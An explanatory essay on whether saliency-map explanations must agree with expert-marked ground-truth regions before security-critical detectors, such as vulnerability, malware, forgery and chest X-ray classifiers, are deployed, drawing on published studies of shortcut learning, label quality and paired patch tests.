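# Should explanations have to match ground truth before a security-critical classifier is deployed?

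## What an agreement requirement would test

A detector is a classifier that decides whether an input contains something harmful or abnormal, such as malware in an app, a vulnerability in source code, a forged patch in a photograph, or disease on a chest X-ray. Developers usually judge a detector by comparing its outputs with known labels on test inputs not used in training. A detector can do well on that comparison while relying on something unrelated to what it is meant to detect. One proposed safeguard therefore adds a second comparison. An explanation method marks the parts of each input that drove the output, experts mark the parts that should have driven it, and whoever controls deployment holds the detector back if the two sets of marks disagree too much.

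The usual measures all belong to the first comparison. Recall is the share of harmful inputs that the detector flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, so it is low if either one is low. Most detectors give each input a score and flag it if the score passes a cut-off. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) covers every possible cut-off, and it equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful input scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. None of these measures depends on which part of the input produced the score.

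The usual performance measures are easy to misread in security-critical detection, partly because harmful inputs are rare. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) describes a detector that catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless inputs. Its ROC curve looks excellent, but with one attack for every hundred harmless inputs, the operator gets 100 false alarms for every 99 real ones. A single missed vulnerability can also have serious consequences, as *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2024) points out. That paper reports a code model whose accuracy and F1 did not reveal its false negative rate, which was 81.77% on a stricter measure called VD-S. Security detectors also face opponents, so Arp and colleagues advise evaluators to assume an attacker who studies the detector and looks for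 weaknesses. They note that a model relying on only a few features may be easier to evade. A chest X-ray detector also has rare positives and serious misses, but diseases don't adapt to evade it.

### One function with one vulnerable line

*Evaluating Line-level Localization Ability of Learning-based Code Vulnerability Detection Models* (Pintore, Piras and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of `path_name`, a C function from BigVul, a dataset of C and C++ functions built from public records of vulnerabilities. On line 14 the function calls `strcpy`, which copies a string of any length into a region of memory. If the string is longer than the space available, the copy runs past the end, and an attacker may be able to exploit the overflow. BigVul marks line 14 as the vulnerable line.

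The detector in this case was CodeBERT, a language model for source code, which the researchers had trained further on Devign, another dataset of labelled C functions. It correctly flagged `path_name` as vulnerable, which counts as a success under recall, precision and F1.

The researchers then computed attributions, which are numbers for how much each part of an input contributed to the model's output. CodeBERT reads code as tokens (words, symbols and fragments of words), so they computed a number for each token and added up the numbers within each line. Shading the code by these line totals produces a saliency map, usually called a heatmap when the input is an image. Most of the weight fell on lines 1, 15, 17, 18 and 19, which include pointer arithmetic and a call to a different copying function, `memcpy`.

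Line 14 is the ground-truth region, the part of the input that the detector should respond to, as determined by annotators or by how the data were made. An agreement score measures how well the explanation matches that region. `path_name` scored 0.04 on the 0 to 1 scale that Pintore and colleagues use.

They also suggest why. Among Devign's vulnerable samples, `memcpy` occurs 766 times, while `strcpy` appears in only 36 samples, so the model may treat `memcpy` as a sign of a vulnerability. `memcpy` would then be a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the available data but is not what the detector is meant to detect. An attacker who knew this could write an overflow without `memcpy`, which would have a better chance of evading detection.

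### The rule, and two rules it resembles

An agreement requirement turns this comparison into a deployment gate, a test that a model must pass before anyone puts it into use. Take $N$ test inputs with annotated regions, compute an agreement score $A_i$ for each, and deploy only if

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} A_i \;\geq\; \tau$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold that the rule-maker sets in advance. Several formulas for $A_i$ are in use, and the common ones give 0 for no overlap and 1 for a perfect match.

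In *Explanation Alignment*, Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan come close to proposing an agreement requirement for deployment. Earlier work had mostly used agreement scores to inspect single inputs. In *Shared Interest* (2021), for instance, Boggust, Hoover and colleagues scored each saliency map against human annotations and used the scores to sort a model's decisions into eight recurring patterns. Bang and colleagues averaged the scores over a dataset, reported the mean alongside accuracy, and suggested that at scale these numbers could be used to distinguish deployable models from misaligned ones.

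Pintore and colleagues average the agreement score over only the vulnerable functions, roughly a thousand of the 18,864 in their test set, because a harmless function has no vulnerable line to mark. A deployment requirement based on that average would not test what triggers false alarms, even though detectors produce many of them when vulnerable functions are rare. Pintore and colleagues also give a score of zero to any vulnerable function the detector misses. This mixes recall into the agreement score, so a detector that finds half of the vulnerable functions cannot score above 0.5, however well its attributions match the vulnerable lines.

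Under an agreement requirement, explanations are compared with ground truth before deployment, so a detector with badly placed attributions should never reach users, and users need never see a saliency map. A developer can meet a duty to show explanations to users, by contrast, by displaying a heatmap beside every output, whatever the heatmap highlights. The hope is that a doctor or an analyst will notice when the highlighted area makes no sense. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, consider the evidence for that hope thin, and cite a randomised study in which showing explanations to clinicians did not offset the harm done by a systematically biased model.

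The agreement requirement also doesn't check individual decisions. A detector that scores 0.8 on half of its inputs and 0 on the rest has the same mean as one that scores 0.4 on every input, and a user learns little about a particular output from either average. The agreement score can't be applied as it stands to new inputs, because they have no ground-truth region. Having an expert mark that region first, such as a lesion, would leave the detector little to do.

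Chapagai and colleagues therefore needed a stand-in. They measured how strongly the attributions concentrated in the chest area, which software had outlined on each X-ray, and tested whether that concentration separated correct flags from wrong ones. At the hospital that supplied the training data, it scored 0.48 and 0.52 for their two models, where 0.5 is chance. The distance between the model's score and its cut-off, a simple measure of confidence, reached 0.65 and 0.66. This is decent evidence against using saliency to warn of errors in single cases. It doesn't settle whether mean agreement can identify the better of two models, and the chest outline is a much coarser target than a marked lesion.

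### Agreement, faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model used, whether or not the model was right to use it. Plausibility is how reasonable the explanation looks to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers routinely confuse the two and that doing so is dangerous. They imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that looks convincing but has little to do with how the model reached its output. They think an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case.

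Suppose CodeBERT responded to the `memcpy` on line 18 of the C function. A saliency map that highlights that line would be faithful but would score close to zero for agreement. A map that highlights only line 14 would score close to 1 and satisfy most security engineers, even though it would misrepresent what CodeBERT responded to.

A high agreement score therefore cannot show that the explanation method behind it is faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg reject human-provided labels as a test of faithfulness because an explanation method has to work on a model's wrong predictions as well as its right ones, and because labels bring in people's expectations of what the model *should* do. Faithfulness needs a different test, and researchers have not agreed on one. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, describes several ways of measuring faithfulness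 that are not equivalent, and *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) concerns criteria that rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

Agreement is closer to plausibility, and some papers treat them as the same thing. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026), a study of language models with some of their attention layers removed, measures plausibility as the overlap between attributions and the text spans that four annotators marked as relevant. Bang and colleagues use one of the same overlap measures, intersection over union, for agreement. But an explanation can be plausible without agreeing with the ground truth. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines plausibility as the property of being convincing, which depends on how someone reacts to the explanation, while agreement depends on a region fixed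 beforehand. An engineer might find it sensible for a map of `path_name` to highlight the line that sets the size of the buffer, but that map would score zero for agreement because BigVul marks line 14.

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, cautioned that a heatmap represents the classifier's view and need not match human intuition or fall on the object of interest. In their example, a handwritten 3 differs from an 8 partly because it lacks strokes on the left. A good heatmap therefore gives weight to that blank area, while one that simply covers the whole digit explains very little.

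This doesn't seem to rule out comparing heatmaps with annotations, though people sometimes read it that way. If a heatmap faithfully shows what the classifier relied on, a mismatch with the region experts marked is information about the classifier, which a deployment gate needs. The blank paper is a harder problem because it is legitimate evidence that an annotator tracing the digit would have left out. Similarly, a function in source code may be vulnerable because it lacks a length check, and annotators have no line to mark for the missing check.

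### What has to hold for a pass to mean anything

A mean score above the threshold tells a buyer or a regulator something about how the detector will behave only if four claims are true:

1. The annotation marks the right evidence.
2. The explanation reports what the model used.
3. The score compares the two fairly.
4. A high score goes with better behaviour in use.

A low score could therefore come from a bad detector, but also from incomplete marks, a misleading map, or a formula that penalises a map for its shape.

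The right evidence depends on the detector's purpose. Arp and colleagues observe that a spurious correlation in one setting can be a valid signal in another, and they recommend stating the objective in advance, then checking what the system has learned against it. An annotator who marks only line 14 has already decided whether `path_name` is valid evidence, perhaps without realizing it.

The map of `path_name` may itself be unreliable. Its line weights come from the attention values in CodeBERT's first layer, and Pintore and colleagues warn that raw attention is often a poor guide to what a model used. They repeated the measurement across their detectors with two other attribution methods, and average agreement stayed low, which makes it less likely that attention alone explains the result. Some shortcuts may not show up on any map. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers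 through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) argues that transparency matters especially when someone is about to deploy a new model, but notes that attribution methods can miss a model's sensitivity to geometric transformations such as rotation, where a heatmap has no patch of pixels to highlight.

The threshold $\tau$ is meaningful only if the rule also names the explanation method, because different methods can produce scores in different ranges. Bang and colleagues scored 195 image classifiers. Mean overlap ranged from 0 to 0.2 with an attribution method called Vanilla Gradients, and from 0.1 to 0.6 with another, Grad-CAM, which they could apply to 150 of the models. A threshold of 0.3 would fail every model under the first method and pass some under the second. A developer who is free to choose the method therefore has considerable influence over the result.

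The link between score and behaviour matters most, and Bang and colleagues found evidence both for and against it. They added a coloured square to the corner of images of handwritten digits, matched its colour to the digit, and trained a model on these images. The model's accuracy was 99.6% when the colours matched and 46.1% when they were randomised. Measuring agreement revealed the problem without the randomised test. The model's most heavily weighted pixel fell on the digit in 4.8% of images, compared with 69.9% for a model trained with random colours. However, the researchers had planted the shortcut where a heatmap could show it, and they knew exactly which pixels made up the digit. For ordinary models, they found no correlation between agreement on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and how well a model transferred to a second image dataset. They suggest that the second dataset's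 small, simple pictures may not have required well-placed attention.

Baniecki, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2023), in *Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth*, retrained one copy of an X-ray classifier so that its heatmaps moved into the regions that radiologists had marked, and another so that its heatmaps moved out of them. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, the original and the two copies had AUCs of 0.84, 0.84 and 0.83, while their heatmaps hit the marked region at rates of 0.11, 0.58 and 0.03. An evaluator who looked only at AUC could not tell the three apart, which is a reason to measure agreement. But the experiment also shows that retraining can change the agreement score substantially while barely changing AUC, and a developer who had to meet an agreement requirement would have a strong incentive to retrain for the score.

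## How an accurate detector can rely on the wrong inputs

A classifier learns whatever separates the labels in its training data. CodeBERT may have reduced its training error by responding to `memcpy`, and nothing in the data marked that function as irrelevant. Most shortcuts in security datasets come from where researchers got their examples, how they labelled them, and how many near-copies they included.

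### Where shortcuts come from

Harmful and harmless examples rarely come from the same place. AndroZoo, a collection of more than 11 million Android apps, draws on 18 sources, including Google Play and several Chinese app stores. Arp and colleagues found that an app picked at random from the collection has roughly an 80% chance of coming from Google Play, while one flagged by about ten antivirus scanners has a 70% chance of coming from a Chinese store. A researcher who ignores this ends up with harmful and harmless apps that differ in origin as well as in behaviour.

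To measure the effect, they combined 10,000 harmless apps from Google Play with 1,000 malicious ones from Chinese stores, then built a second dataset in which the malicious apps also came from Google Play. They trained a simple classifier on each dataset, using the input features of two published malware detectors. Recall fell from 96% to 85% with one set of features and from 88% to 73% with the other, while accuracy fell by 2.5% at most. The address play.google.com was among the five strongest signs of a harmless app. Some of the drop could have occurred because malware that got past Google's checks may be harder to detect, but that wouldn't explain why the address was such a strong sign of a harmless app.

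Simulated attacks can add their own patterns to a dataset. CIC-IDS-2017, a popular dataset of network traffic, includes examples of Heartbleed, an attack that tricks a server into sending back part of its memory. The simulated attacks never closed the connection between messages, so timing alone was enough to identify almost every Heartbleed sample. The quarter of the data that researchers set aside for testing contained only three Heartbleed samples.

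Labels can also lead a detector to rely on the wrong inputs. Security researchers often take them from VirusTotal, a service that runs each file past many antivirus scanners, and the scanners don't always agree. A detector trained on these labels partly learns what the scanners react to. In other cases the label is right, but the model's input lacks the evidence for it. VulDeePecker, a neural network for finding vulnerabilities, cuts each piece of code to 50 tokens and replaces numbers with placeholders. Arp and colleagues point out that it can then be impossible to tell whether the data fits into the buffer. The sample is still labeled, so anything the network learns from it must come from other features of the code.

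A classifier's reliance on copied code is harder to notice when the programs are only near-copies of each other. Arp and colleagues tested two classifiers that identify a program's author, using programs from a coding competition in which 204 programmers each solved the same eight tasks. Most competitors pasted a personal template into every solution, including code that the solution never used. Removing the unused code from the test programs reduced the accuracy of both classifiers by 48%. After removing it from the training programs as well and retraining, accuracy was only 6% and 7% below the original. The classifiers could therefore have learned the programmers' coding style from the start, but they relied on the template because it was easier to learn.

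Arp and colleagues found spurious correlations in a fifth of the 30 security papers they reviewed. This is probably an underestimate, because they gave papers the benefit of the doubt and often couldn't judge whether a paper had the problem if it didn't try to explain its model. The problem has not gone away, and *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) still recommends their list of pitfalls to anyone designing an experiment.

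### Why the usual test set misses them

Researchers normally collect one dataset and split it at random into training and test sets. Any cue that correlates with the label therefore does so equally in both sets.

Suppose a cue appears in 90% of harmful inputs and 10% of harmless ones, and a model flags an input exactly when the cue is present. If $\pi$ is the share of inputs that are harmful, then

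$$\text{accuracy} = 0.9\,\pi + 0.9\,(1-\pi) = 0.9$$

The model has 90% recall and is 90% accurate whatever the mix of harmful and benign samples. A larger test set from the same source would only give more precise estimates of the same numbers. The model would also score higher than one that detects the harmful behaviour itself with 85% recall and a 15% false positive rate, so a developer who picks the highest scorer would pick the model that relies on the shortcut.

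Now suppose attackers learn about the cue and leave it out, so that it appears in only 10% of harmful inputs. Recall falls to 10%. The model flags harmful and harmless inputs at the same rate, which is no better than flagging at random. If 1% of inputs are harmful, however, accuracy barely moves:

$$0.1 \times 0.01 + 0.9 \times 0.99 = 0.892$$

An operator who tracked accuracy after deployment would see it fall by less than a percentage point, even as the share of attacks detected fell from 90% to 10%.

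Comparing a detector with a much simpler model can sometimes reveal this problem. Arp and colleagues compared Kitsune, a detector made of many small neural networks, with a rule that only counted packets in each ten-second window. They tested both on a recording of network traffic in which the Mirai malware spreads among household devices. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the rule caught 99.6% of the malicious packets and Kitsune caught 88.2%. All the harmless traffic seemed to stop when the attack began, which made the attack far too easy to detect. A high score on this recording is therefore poor evidence that a detector can detect attacks, though the comparison doesn't prove that Kitsune used the packet rate.

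Showing what a particular model relies on requires an intervention test, in which the evaluator changes a chosen part of the input and observes whether the output changes. External validation tests a model on data from a place, time or source that did not supply the training data, and can show that the model fails there.

### Three older cases

In 2022, researchers re-examined a neural network whose developers had reported at least 99.9% precision and recall in separating VPN traffic (traffic sent through an encrypted private connection) from other traffic. The network read the first 784 bytes of each session. Roughly 90% of the VPN samples lacked an Ethernet header, a block of addressing information that all the other samples had, and the missing header shifted the bytes that followed. Byte 49 held a protocol number in samples without the header and part of a hardware address in samples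 with it. A small decision tree that checked only bytes 43, 47 and 49 reproduced all the network's outputs on the original test cases.

The researchers then overwrote those three bytes in the VPN samples to resemble other traffic. If the network had depended on them, it should have misclassified the VPN samples, but its F1 stayed at 0.955. Scrambling longer stretches lowered F1 to 0.856 for bytes 32 to 63, 0.734 for the first 64 bytes and 0.398 for the first 128, when the network did about as well as a coin flip. Scrambled inputs look unlike anything in the training data, which may account for part of the fall. Still, more than 80% of the bytes were intact at that point, and the network could barely use them to classify the traffic.

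This result is a problem for anyone who wants to certify a model from an explanation. The tree matched the network's behaviour perfectly on ordinary inputs and identified a real flaw in the data, but the network could also use other shortcuts. An evaluator who removed the three bytes and saw no change might have approved a model that was relying on equally bad evidence elsewhere.

In *Explaining Vulnerabilities of Deep Learning to Adversarial Malware Binaries* (2019), Demetrio, Biggio and colleagues used explanations of a malware detector to build an attack on it. The detector, MalConv, is a neural network that classifies Windows programs from their raw bytes. The researchers computed attributions with integrated gradients, a method that moves step by step from an empty input to the real one and adds up how strongly each byte affects the output along the way. Much of the attribution went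 to the file headers, which describe the program to the operating system. Some went to the DOS header, a leftover from the 1980s in which modern Windows uses only two values.

Demetrio and colleagues kept those two values and used an algorithm to choose new values for the other 58 bytes of the DOS header. The changed programs would run as before. After the changes, the detector classified 52 of 60 malware samples as harmless.

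This is strong evidence that MalConv responds to bytes that should not matter. It is weaker evidence that MalConv normally relied on the DOS header to recognise malware, because the algorithm searched for the values that would most mislead it. Earlier attacks had fooled the same network by adding bytes to the end of the file, where there had been nothing to rely on. The attributions were also less one-sided than the paper's abstract suggests, because the section containing the program's code had a large influence, although other headers outweighed it.

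The best-known medical case is DeGrave, Janizek and Lee's (2021) study of models that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays. The models' developers had typically taken positive and negative images from different sources. The models did very well on held-out images from those sources and much worse on images from other hospitals. Saliency maps highlighted features such as text markers near the edge of the image. External validation alone can't identify the cause of a failure, because patients, machines and disease severity also differ between hospitals. The maps and the way the datasets had been assembled were therefore an important part of the argument. Even at a hospital that supplied training data, the source of an image would not have helped a model detect COVID-19, because patients with and without the disease would go through the same machines.

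### Vulnerable functions and their patches

A vulnerability fix in source code provides an unusually clean intervention test. It leaves two nearly identical versions of a function, one that is vulnerable and one that shouldn't be. A detector that responds to the flaw should flag the first version and pass the second.

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?*, applied this test to general-purpose language models that were fine-tuned, or trained further, on labelled code. They merged three public collections of C and C++ functions and built two datasets around the same 24,747 vulnerable functions. One dataset also contained 19,418 unrelated harmless functions, and the other contained 19,418 patched versions. They fine-tuned five open models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters on each dataset.

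When the models trained and tested on unrelated harmless functions, F1 was between 78% and 84%. When Huang and colleagues tested the same models on patched functions, the false positive rate rose to between 94% and 95%. The figures for one of the five, Qwen3-8B, are typical:

| Harmless functions in training | Harmless functions in test | Recall | False positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | Unrelated | 84.4% | 22.8% | 83.7% |
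| Unrelated | Patched | 97.5% | 94.4% | 72.7% |
| Patched | Patched | 72.4% | 62.5% | 66.1% |

An F1 of 72.7% is only slightly better than flagging every function, which would score about 72% because about 56% of the functions in the paired dataset are vulnerable.

The recall figures in the top two rows are odd, because the same model finds 84% of the vulnerable functions in one test and 97% in the other, though both tests draw them from the same pool. A plausible explanation is that Huang and colleagues split the two datasets into training and test parts separately. They kept each vulnerable function on the same side as its patch, but a vulnerable function in the paired test could still appear in the training part of the other dataset. Most of them would, since they used nine-tenths of each dataset for training. The model may then have memorised those functions and flagged the patched versions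 as near-copies, in which case 94% overstates the false positive rate on unfamiliar code.

The bottom row avoids this problem because training and testing used the same split, but the five models' accuracy was still only 55.6% to 58.3%, about what flagging everything would achieve. Wrong labels may account for some of this. Huang and colleagues justify their choice of source collections by noting that label accuracy exceeds 50% in each, but almost half the labels in a collection could be wrong and it would still meet that standard. If a function was never vulnerable, its "patch" fixed nothing, and no detector could separate the two versions for the right reason.

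Fine-tuning the models to write out their reasoning before answering reduced false alarms. For Llama-3.1-8B, trained on unrelated harmless functions, the false positive rate on patched code dropped from 94.4% to 64.6%. Huang and colleagues call this a significant mitigation, but recall also dropped, from 97.0% to 69.4%. The gap between recall and false positive rate, which measures how well the model separates vulnerable from patched code, widened only from 2.6 to 4.8 percentage points, so most of the drop in false alarms came from the model flagging less code overall.

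Huang and colleagues also made changes that should not affect the answer, such as renaming a function, adding comments or inserting code that never runs. F1 fell by 3.9 to 7.2 percentage points for the models without written reasoning, and by at most about 1.1 points for those with it. Written reasoning therefore made the models less sensitive to irrelevant changes, though it barely helped them recognise a fix.

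The models could recognize some fixes. In a further experiment, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned them on complete pairs and grouped the test pairs by how similar the two versions were. When the versions were almost identical, Qwen3-8B flagged 47% of the vulnerable functions and 39% of the patched ones. With larger edits, it flagged 61% and 33%. The model may have used the size of the edit as a cue, but Huang and colleagues acknowledge that small edits are harder for anyone to judge, including a human expert.

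Huang and colleagues report that language models also consistently failed to tell vulnerable code from its patch on two earlier paired benchmarks, PrimeVul (2024) and SV-TrustEval-C (2025), though those models had not been fine-tuned for the task. They doubt that larger models would avoid this problem, but they did not test any, and the largest current models have far more than 8 billion parameters. Their result is best read as a warning about a common way of building detectors, and a reason to run the paired test on any model before deploying it.

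A paired test also catches detectors that focus on the right line but can't tell whether it is vulnerable, which an agreement score can miss. Pintore and colleagues found low agreement in vulnerability detectors, but a detector could give all of its weight to the right line and still fail. For example, a developer might fix `path_name` by replacing the `strcpy` on line 14 with a copy that checks the length. A detector that highlights line 14 and flags the code in both versions would get a perfect agreement score on the vulnerable one, even though it had only learned where vulnerabilities tend to be and not what makes code vulnerable.

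### When an unexpected feature is acceptable

Some features that an expert would not have marked are still good evidence. Features are better judged by whether they will keep predicting the label where the detector will be used, including after attackers find out about them.

Heartbleed has examples of both kinds. In the CIC-IDS-2017 data, the size of the largest packet the server sent back was enough to identify every attack. An annotator who expected the evidence to be in the attacker's malformed request might not have marked the reply, but the attack makes the reply large because the reply carries the stolen memory. An attacker can shrink it only by stealing less at a time. The other example, the open connection, results only from how the tool that generated the data works, and an attacker can close the connection without giving anything up.

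Whether an input is wrong also depends on what the detector is for. Arp and colleagues give the example of a dataset in which many attacks come from one region of the network, so a model may learn to detect a range of IP addresses. That might be acceptable in a filter updated daily to block a current campaign, but it would be a serious fault in a product meant to recognise attacks from anywhere.

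An agreement score can't distinguish among these features because they all fall outside the marked region. A low score is a reason to look more closely, but an intervention test or external validation is needed to establish whether the feature is a liability. Medical detectors may be able to use unexpected features more safely because they face no opponent. If a feature nobody had thought to mark consistently predicted the disease across hospitals, rejecting the model for using it could deprive patients of a correct diagnosis.

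In security, a feature that has been reliable so far may stop working as soon as an attacker learns of it. The attacker can remove a cue from harmful inputs, as in the example where recall fell to 10%, or add a cue that the model associates with harmless ones. For example, if a detector treats play.google.com as a sign of safety, a malware author can paste that address into the app.

Attackers can also plant a cue for harm in harmless inputs. In the 90% example, suppose 100 of 10,000 inputs are harmful. The model initially raises 90 correct flags and 990 false alarms. If an attacker gets the cue into 90% of the harmless inputs, perhaps by slipping it into a popular software library, false alarms rise to 8,910. Recall is still 90%, but the analysts who check the flags would probably switch the detector off.

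A shortcut can be easy to remove once someone has identified it. Demetrio and colleagues note that a human expert would not fall for their attack, because anyone can replace the altered DOS header with a normal one. A developer could do this to every file before passing it to MalConv. The developer should then test again, because removing three bytes left the VPN classifier just as accurate and just as dependent on bad evidence.

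## Marking the regions a detector should use

An agreement score needs a ground-truth region for every input it covers. Evaluators can take these regions from existing records, pay experts to draw them, or save them when they create the data. These methods produce different kinds of mistakes.

### Five sources of marks

For code, security fixes are the easiest source of marked regions. When a developer repairs a vulnerability in a commit (a recorded set of edits to a program), a script can mark the old lines that the commit deleted or changed. Nobody has to read the code, so the method can cover thousands of functions. But it assumes that everything the commit changed was part of the vulnerability.

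Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024), in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, checked a similar assumption, that every function changed by a fix had been vulnerable. Two security researchers independently reviewed 300 functions labeled vulnerable, 100 from each of three popular datasets. They concluded that only 39 of the functions from BigVul, 47 from Devign and 65 from DiverseVul were the source of a vulnerability.

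Of the 146 wrong labels, 41 came from commits mistaken for security fixes, and 34 came from unrelated edits, such as new comments or deleted whitespace. The other 71 came from structural changes. For example, fixing a buffer overflow may require a new size parameter, and the developer must then edit every function that passes it. A script would mark all of those edits, and a detector that rightly ignored them would score lower. Checking the labels by hand took more than 150 hours, or about half an hour per function.

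Medical detectors usually need experts to mark the images. In *AI for interpreting screening mammograms* (Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues, 2024), two radiologists with over 20 years of experience each drew tight boxes around the signs of cancer in 856 cases, with up to four images per case. They knew from pathology reports which breast contained the cancer. Boxes are quicker to draw than outlines, but they also include healthy tissue. A round lesion fills only 79% of the smallest square that contains it, so a saliency map that matched the lesion exactly would have an intersection over union (the area shared by the map and the box, divided by the total area they cover) of only 0.79.

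Forged images are easier to mark, because software that alters part of a photograph can save a mask of that part. This takes almost no extra work and is accurate to the pixel, but one edit can have several reasonable masks. Uluirmak and Kurban (2026), in *Image Forgery Detection under Generative and Composited Background Replacement*, saved three for each image: the subject, the region they changed on purpose, and every pixel whose value changed by more than 10 grey levels. If a tool also relights a person to match a new background, the third mask includes the person but the second doesn't.

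Malware analysts usually have only a compiled program with its function names removed, and published reports rarely connect a malicious behaviour to a particular function. In *Identifying Adversary Tactics and Techniques in Malware Binaries with an LLM Agent*, Xuan, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected the leaked source code of 18 malware projects, labelled functions by hand with the attack techniques they implement, and matched each one to its compiled version. This produced labels for only 122 functions.

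Taking the labels from expert reports would have been worse. Xuan and colleagues had detailed reports for two other malware samples, which together correctly identified seven techniques. The researchers' own detection tool found an average of 10.5 more per sample, which they confirmed by hand. An evaluator who relied on the reports would have treated most of the malicious behaviour as harmless.

Evaluators can also plant a signal, as Bang and colleagues did when they added coloured squares to images of digits. They then know its location for certain and can record it without extra work. However, a flaw that a script inserts into harmless code may stand out in ways that real flaws don't, so a detector could highlight the correct line for the wrong reason. The simulated Heartbleed attacks had a similar problem because they never closed their connections.

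### Vulnerabilities with no line to mark

A missing check is a common cause of vulnerabilities, and a script can't mark code that isn't there. *Hunting for Truth* (Ganz, Rall and colleagues, 2023) discusses an example from libxml2, a library for reading XML files. The function `xmlStrncat` joins two strings. On line 23 it measures the first string and stores the length as a signed integer, which becomes negative if the string is long enough. Line 26 uses that number to request memory and requests too little, so the `memcpy` on line 31 writes past the end of the allocated memory.

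The fix added two lines after line 23 that stop the function if the length is negative. It didn't change or delete any existing line, so a script would find no region in the vulnerable version. Ganz and colleagues note that the maintainers decided against another fix, which was to change the type of number that the length-measuring function returns. With that fix, the script would have marked a line in a different function. A human annotator could reasonably choose line 23, 26 or 31.

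The cause of a vulnerability may also lie outside the function the detector sees. One function in DiverseVul divides by `num_splits` and crashes if it is zero, but whether it is ever zero depends on the code that calls the function. Risse and colleagues found that all 151 truly vulnerable functions in their sample required information from outside the function to be identified as vulnerable. For 82 of 90 functions labelled as secure, they were also able to invent a context in which the function would be vulnerable.

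Marking the division is still reasonable, since the program crashes there. But a detector that highlights it has found a risky operation and cannot have established that the operation is exploitable, because the same line could be harmless in another program.

But missing context doesn't excuse every low agreement score. If the function lacks the evidence, something else must explain why detectors do so well on these datasets. Risse and colleagues trained a simple classifier on word counts alone, and it reached an F1 of 0.86 on BigVul, compared with 0.96 for the best published detector. On DiverseVul it reached 0.11, compared with 0.48. They don't claim to have proved that the published detectors rely on word frequencies, but their result shows that a detector can score well on BigVul by doing so.

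Harmless inputs have no region to mark. An evaluator can use an empty mask for a forgery detector that outputs its own map of suspect pixels, and count every marked pixel as an error. An empty mask doesn't work well for attributions, because many procedures highlight something in every input. Ganz and colleagues, for instance, rescale the attributions and take the ten highest-ranked lines, so a harmless function would also get ten highlighted lines.

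### Finding ground truth by crashing the program

Ganz and colleagues avoid annotators by testing whether the highlighted code leads to a real crash. They use a fuzzer, a tool that runs a program on large numbers of altered inputs and records the ones that make it fail. A directed fuzzer favours inputs that bring the program closer to chosen lines. The method has four steps:

1. A detector flags a function, and an explanation method ranks its lines.
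2. The ten highest-ranked lines become the targets of a directed fuzzer, which runs for an hour.
3. A debugger replays each crash and pauses whenever the program reaches a highlighted line.
4. The researchers calculate how many distinct crashes the fuzzer found per execution path, how often the program reached highlighted lines before crashing, and how far those lines were from the crash.

They call the crash location local ground truth because it concerns individual statements, not the whole program. The method can handle bugs caused by a missing check. `xmlStrncat` crashes on line 31, a location that doesn't depend on how the bug is fixed, and the method gives line 26 some weight because it runs shortly before the crash.

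The researchers applied the method to known vulnerable versions of three open-source C programs. GNNExplainer, an explanation method for neural networks that read code as a graph, scored 15.5% for reaching highlighted lines, while randomly chosen lines scored 8.2%. This comparison is fairly demanding because the random lines came from functions already known to contain bugs. Even so, the best explanations led to the crash much less often than a reader of a saliency map might expect.

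The fuzzer also reproduced seven known crashes faster when it targeted lines from another explanation method, SmoothGrad, than an ordinary fuzzer did with no targets. One crash took 15 minutes instead of 39. This is weaker evidence for the explanations, since targeting any line in the right function might have helped.

If the fuzzer finds no crash, the evaluator learns very little, because the fuzzer may have run out of time or the vulnerability may leak data without causing a crash. Fuzzing also requires a complete program that compiles and runs, while many detectors are trained and tested on isolated functions. A line can also get credit merely because the program always executes it on the way to the crash, although the distance measure partly corrects for this.

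Using the method to decide whether to deploy a detector would raise a further problem, because a low score could mean either a bad explanation or a bad detector. Ganz and colleagues designed it to compare explanation methods, and they treat an explanation as better if it leads to the vulnerability. If a detector relies on a shortcut, a faithful explanation will send the fuzzer to the wrong place and score badly.

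### When the mask covers the other side of the edit

Uluirmak and Kurban's benchmark, BG-REAL, shows how much a score can depend on the choice of mask. It contains 25,624 images made from 2,485 photographs. In most of the forgeries, the tool kept the subject and replaced everything behind it, so the mask covers everything but the subject. In the others, which they call local edits, the tool added or removed one background object, and the mask covers only that area.

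They tested six existing forgery detectors that produce their own maps of suspect pixels, so these results don't depend on an attribution method. One of their measures was the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

$TP$ and $FP$ are the numbers of marked pixels inside and outside the mask, while $FN$ and $TN$ are the numbers of unmarked pixels inside and outside it. A perfect map scores 1, a map unrelated to the mask scores about 0, and a perfectly inverted map scores −1. All six detectors scored below zero, the lowest at −0.42. They tended to mark the preserved subject. Their training images mostly showed objects cut from one photograph and pasted into another, and in BG-REAL the subject is the part that looks pasted.

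The detectors may not have been wrong. Suppose a forger pastes a car from one photograph onto a beach from another. A dataset of pasted objects would mask the car, while BG-REAL would mask the beach, even if both datasets contained the same image. Switching masks would reverse the sign of the MCC, so −0.42 on that image would become 0.42.

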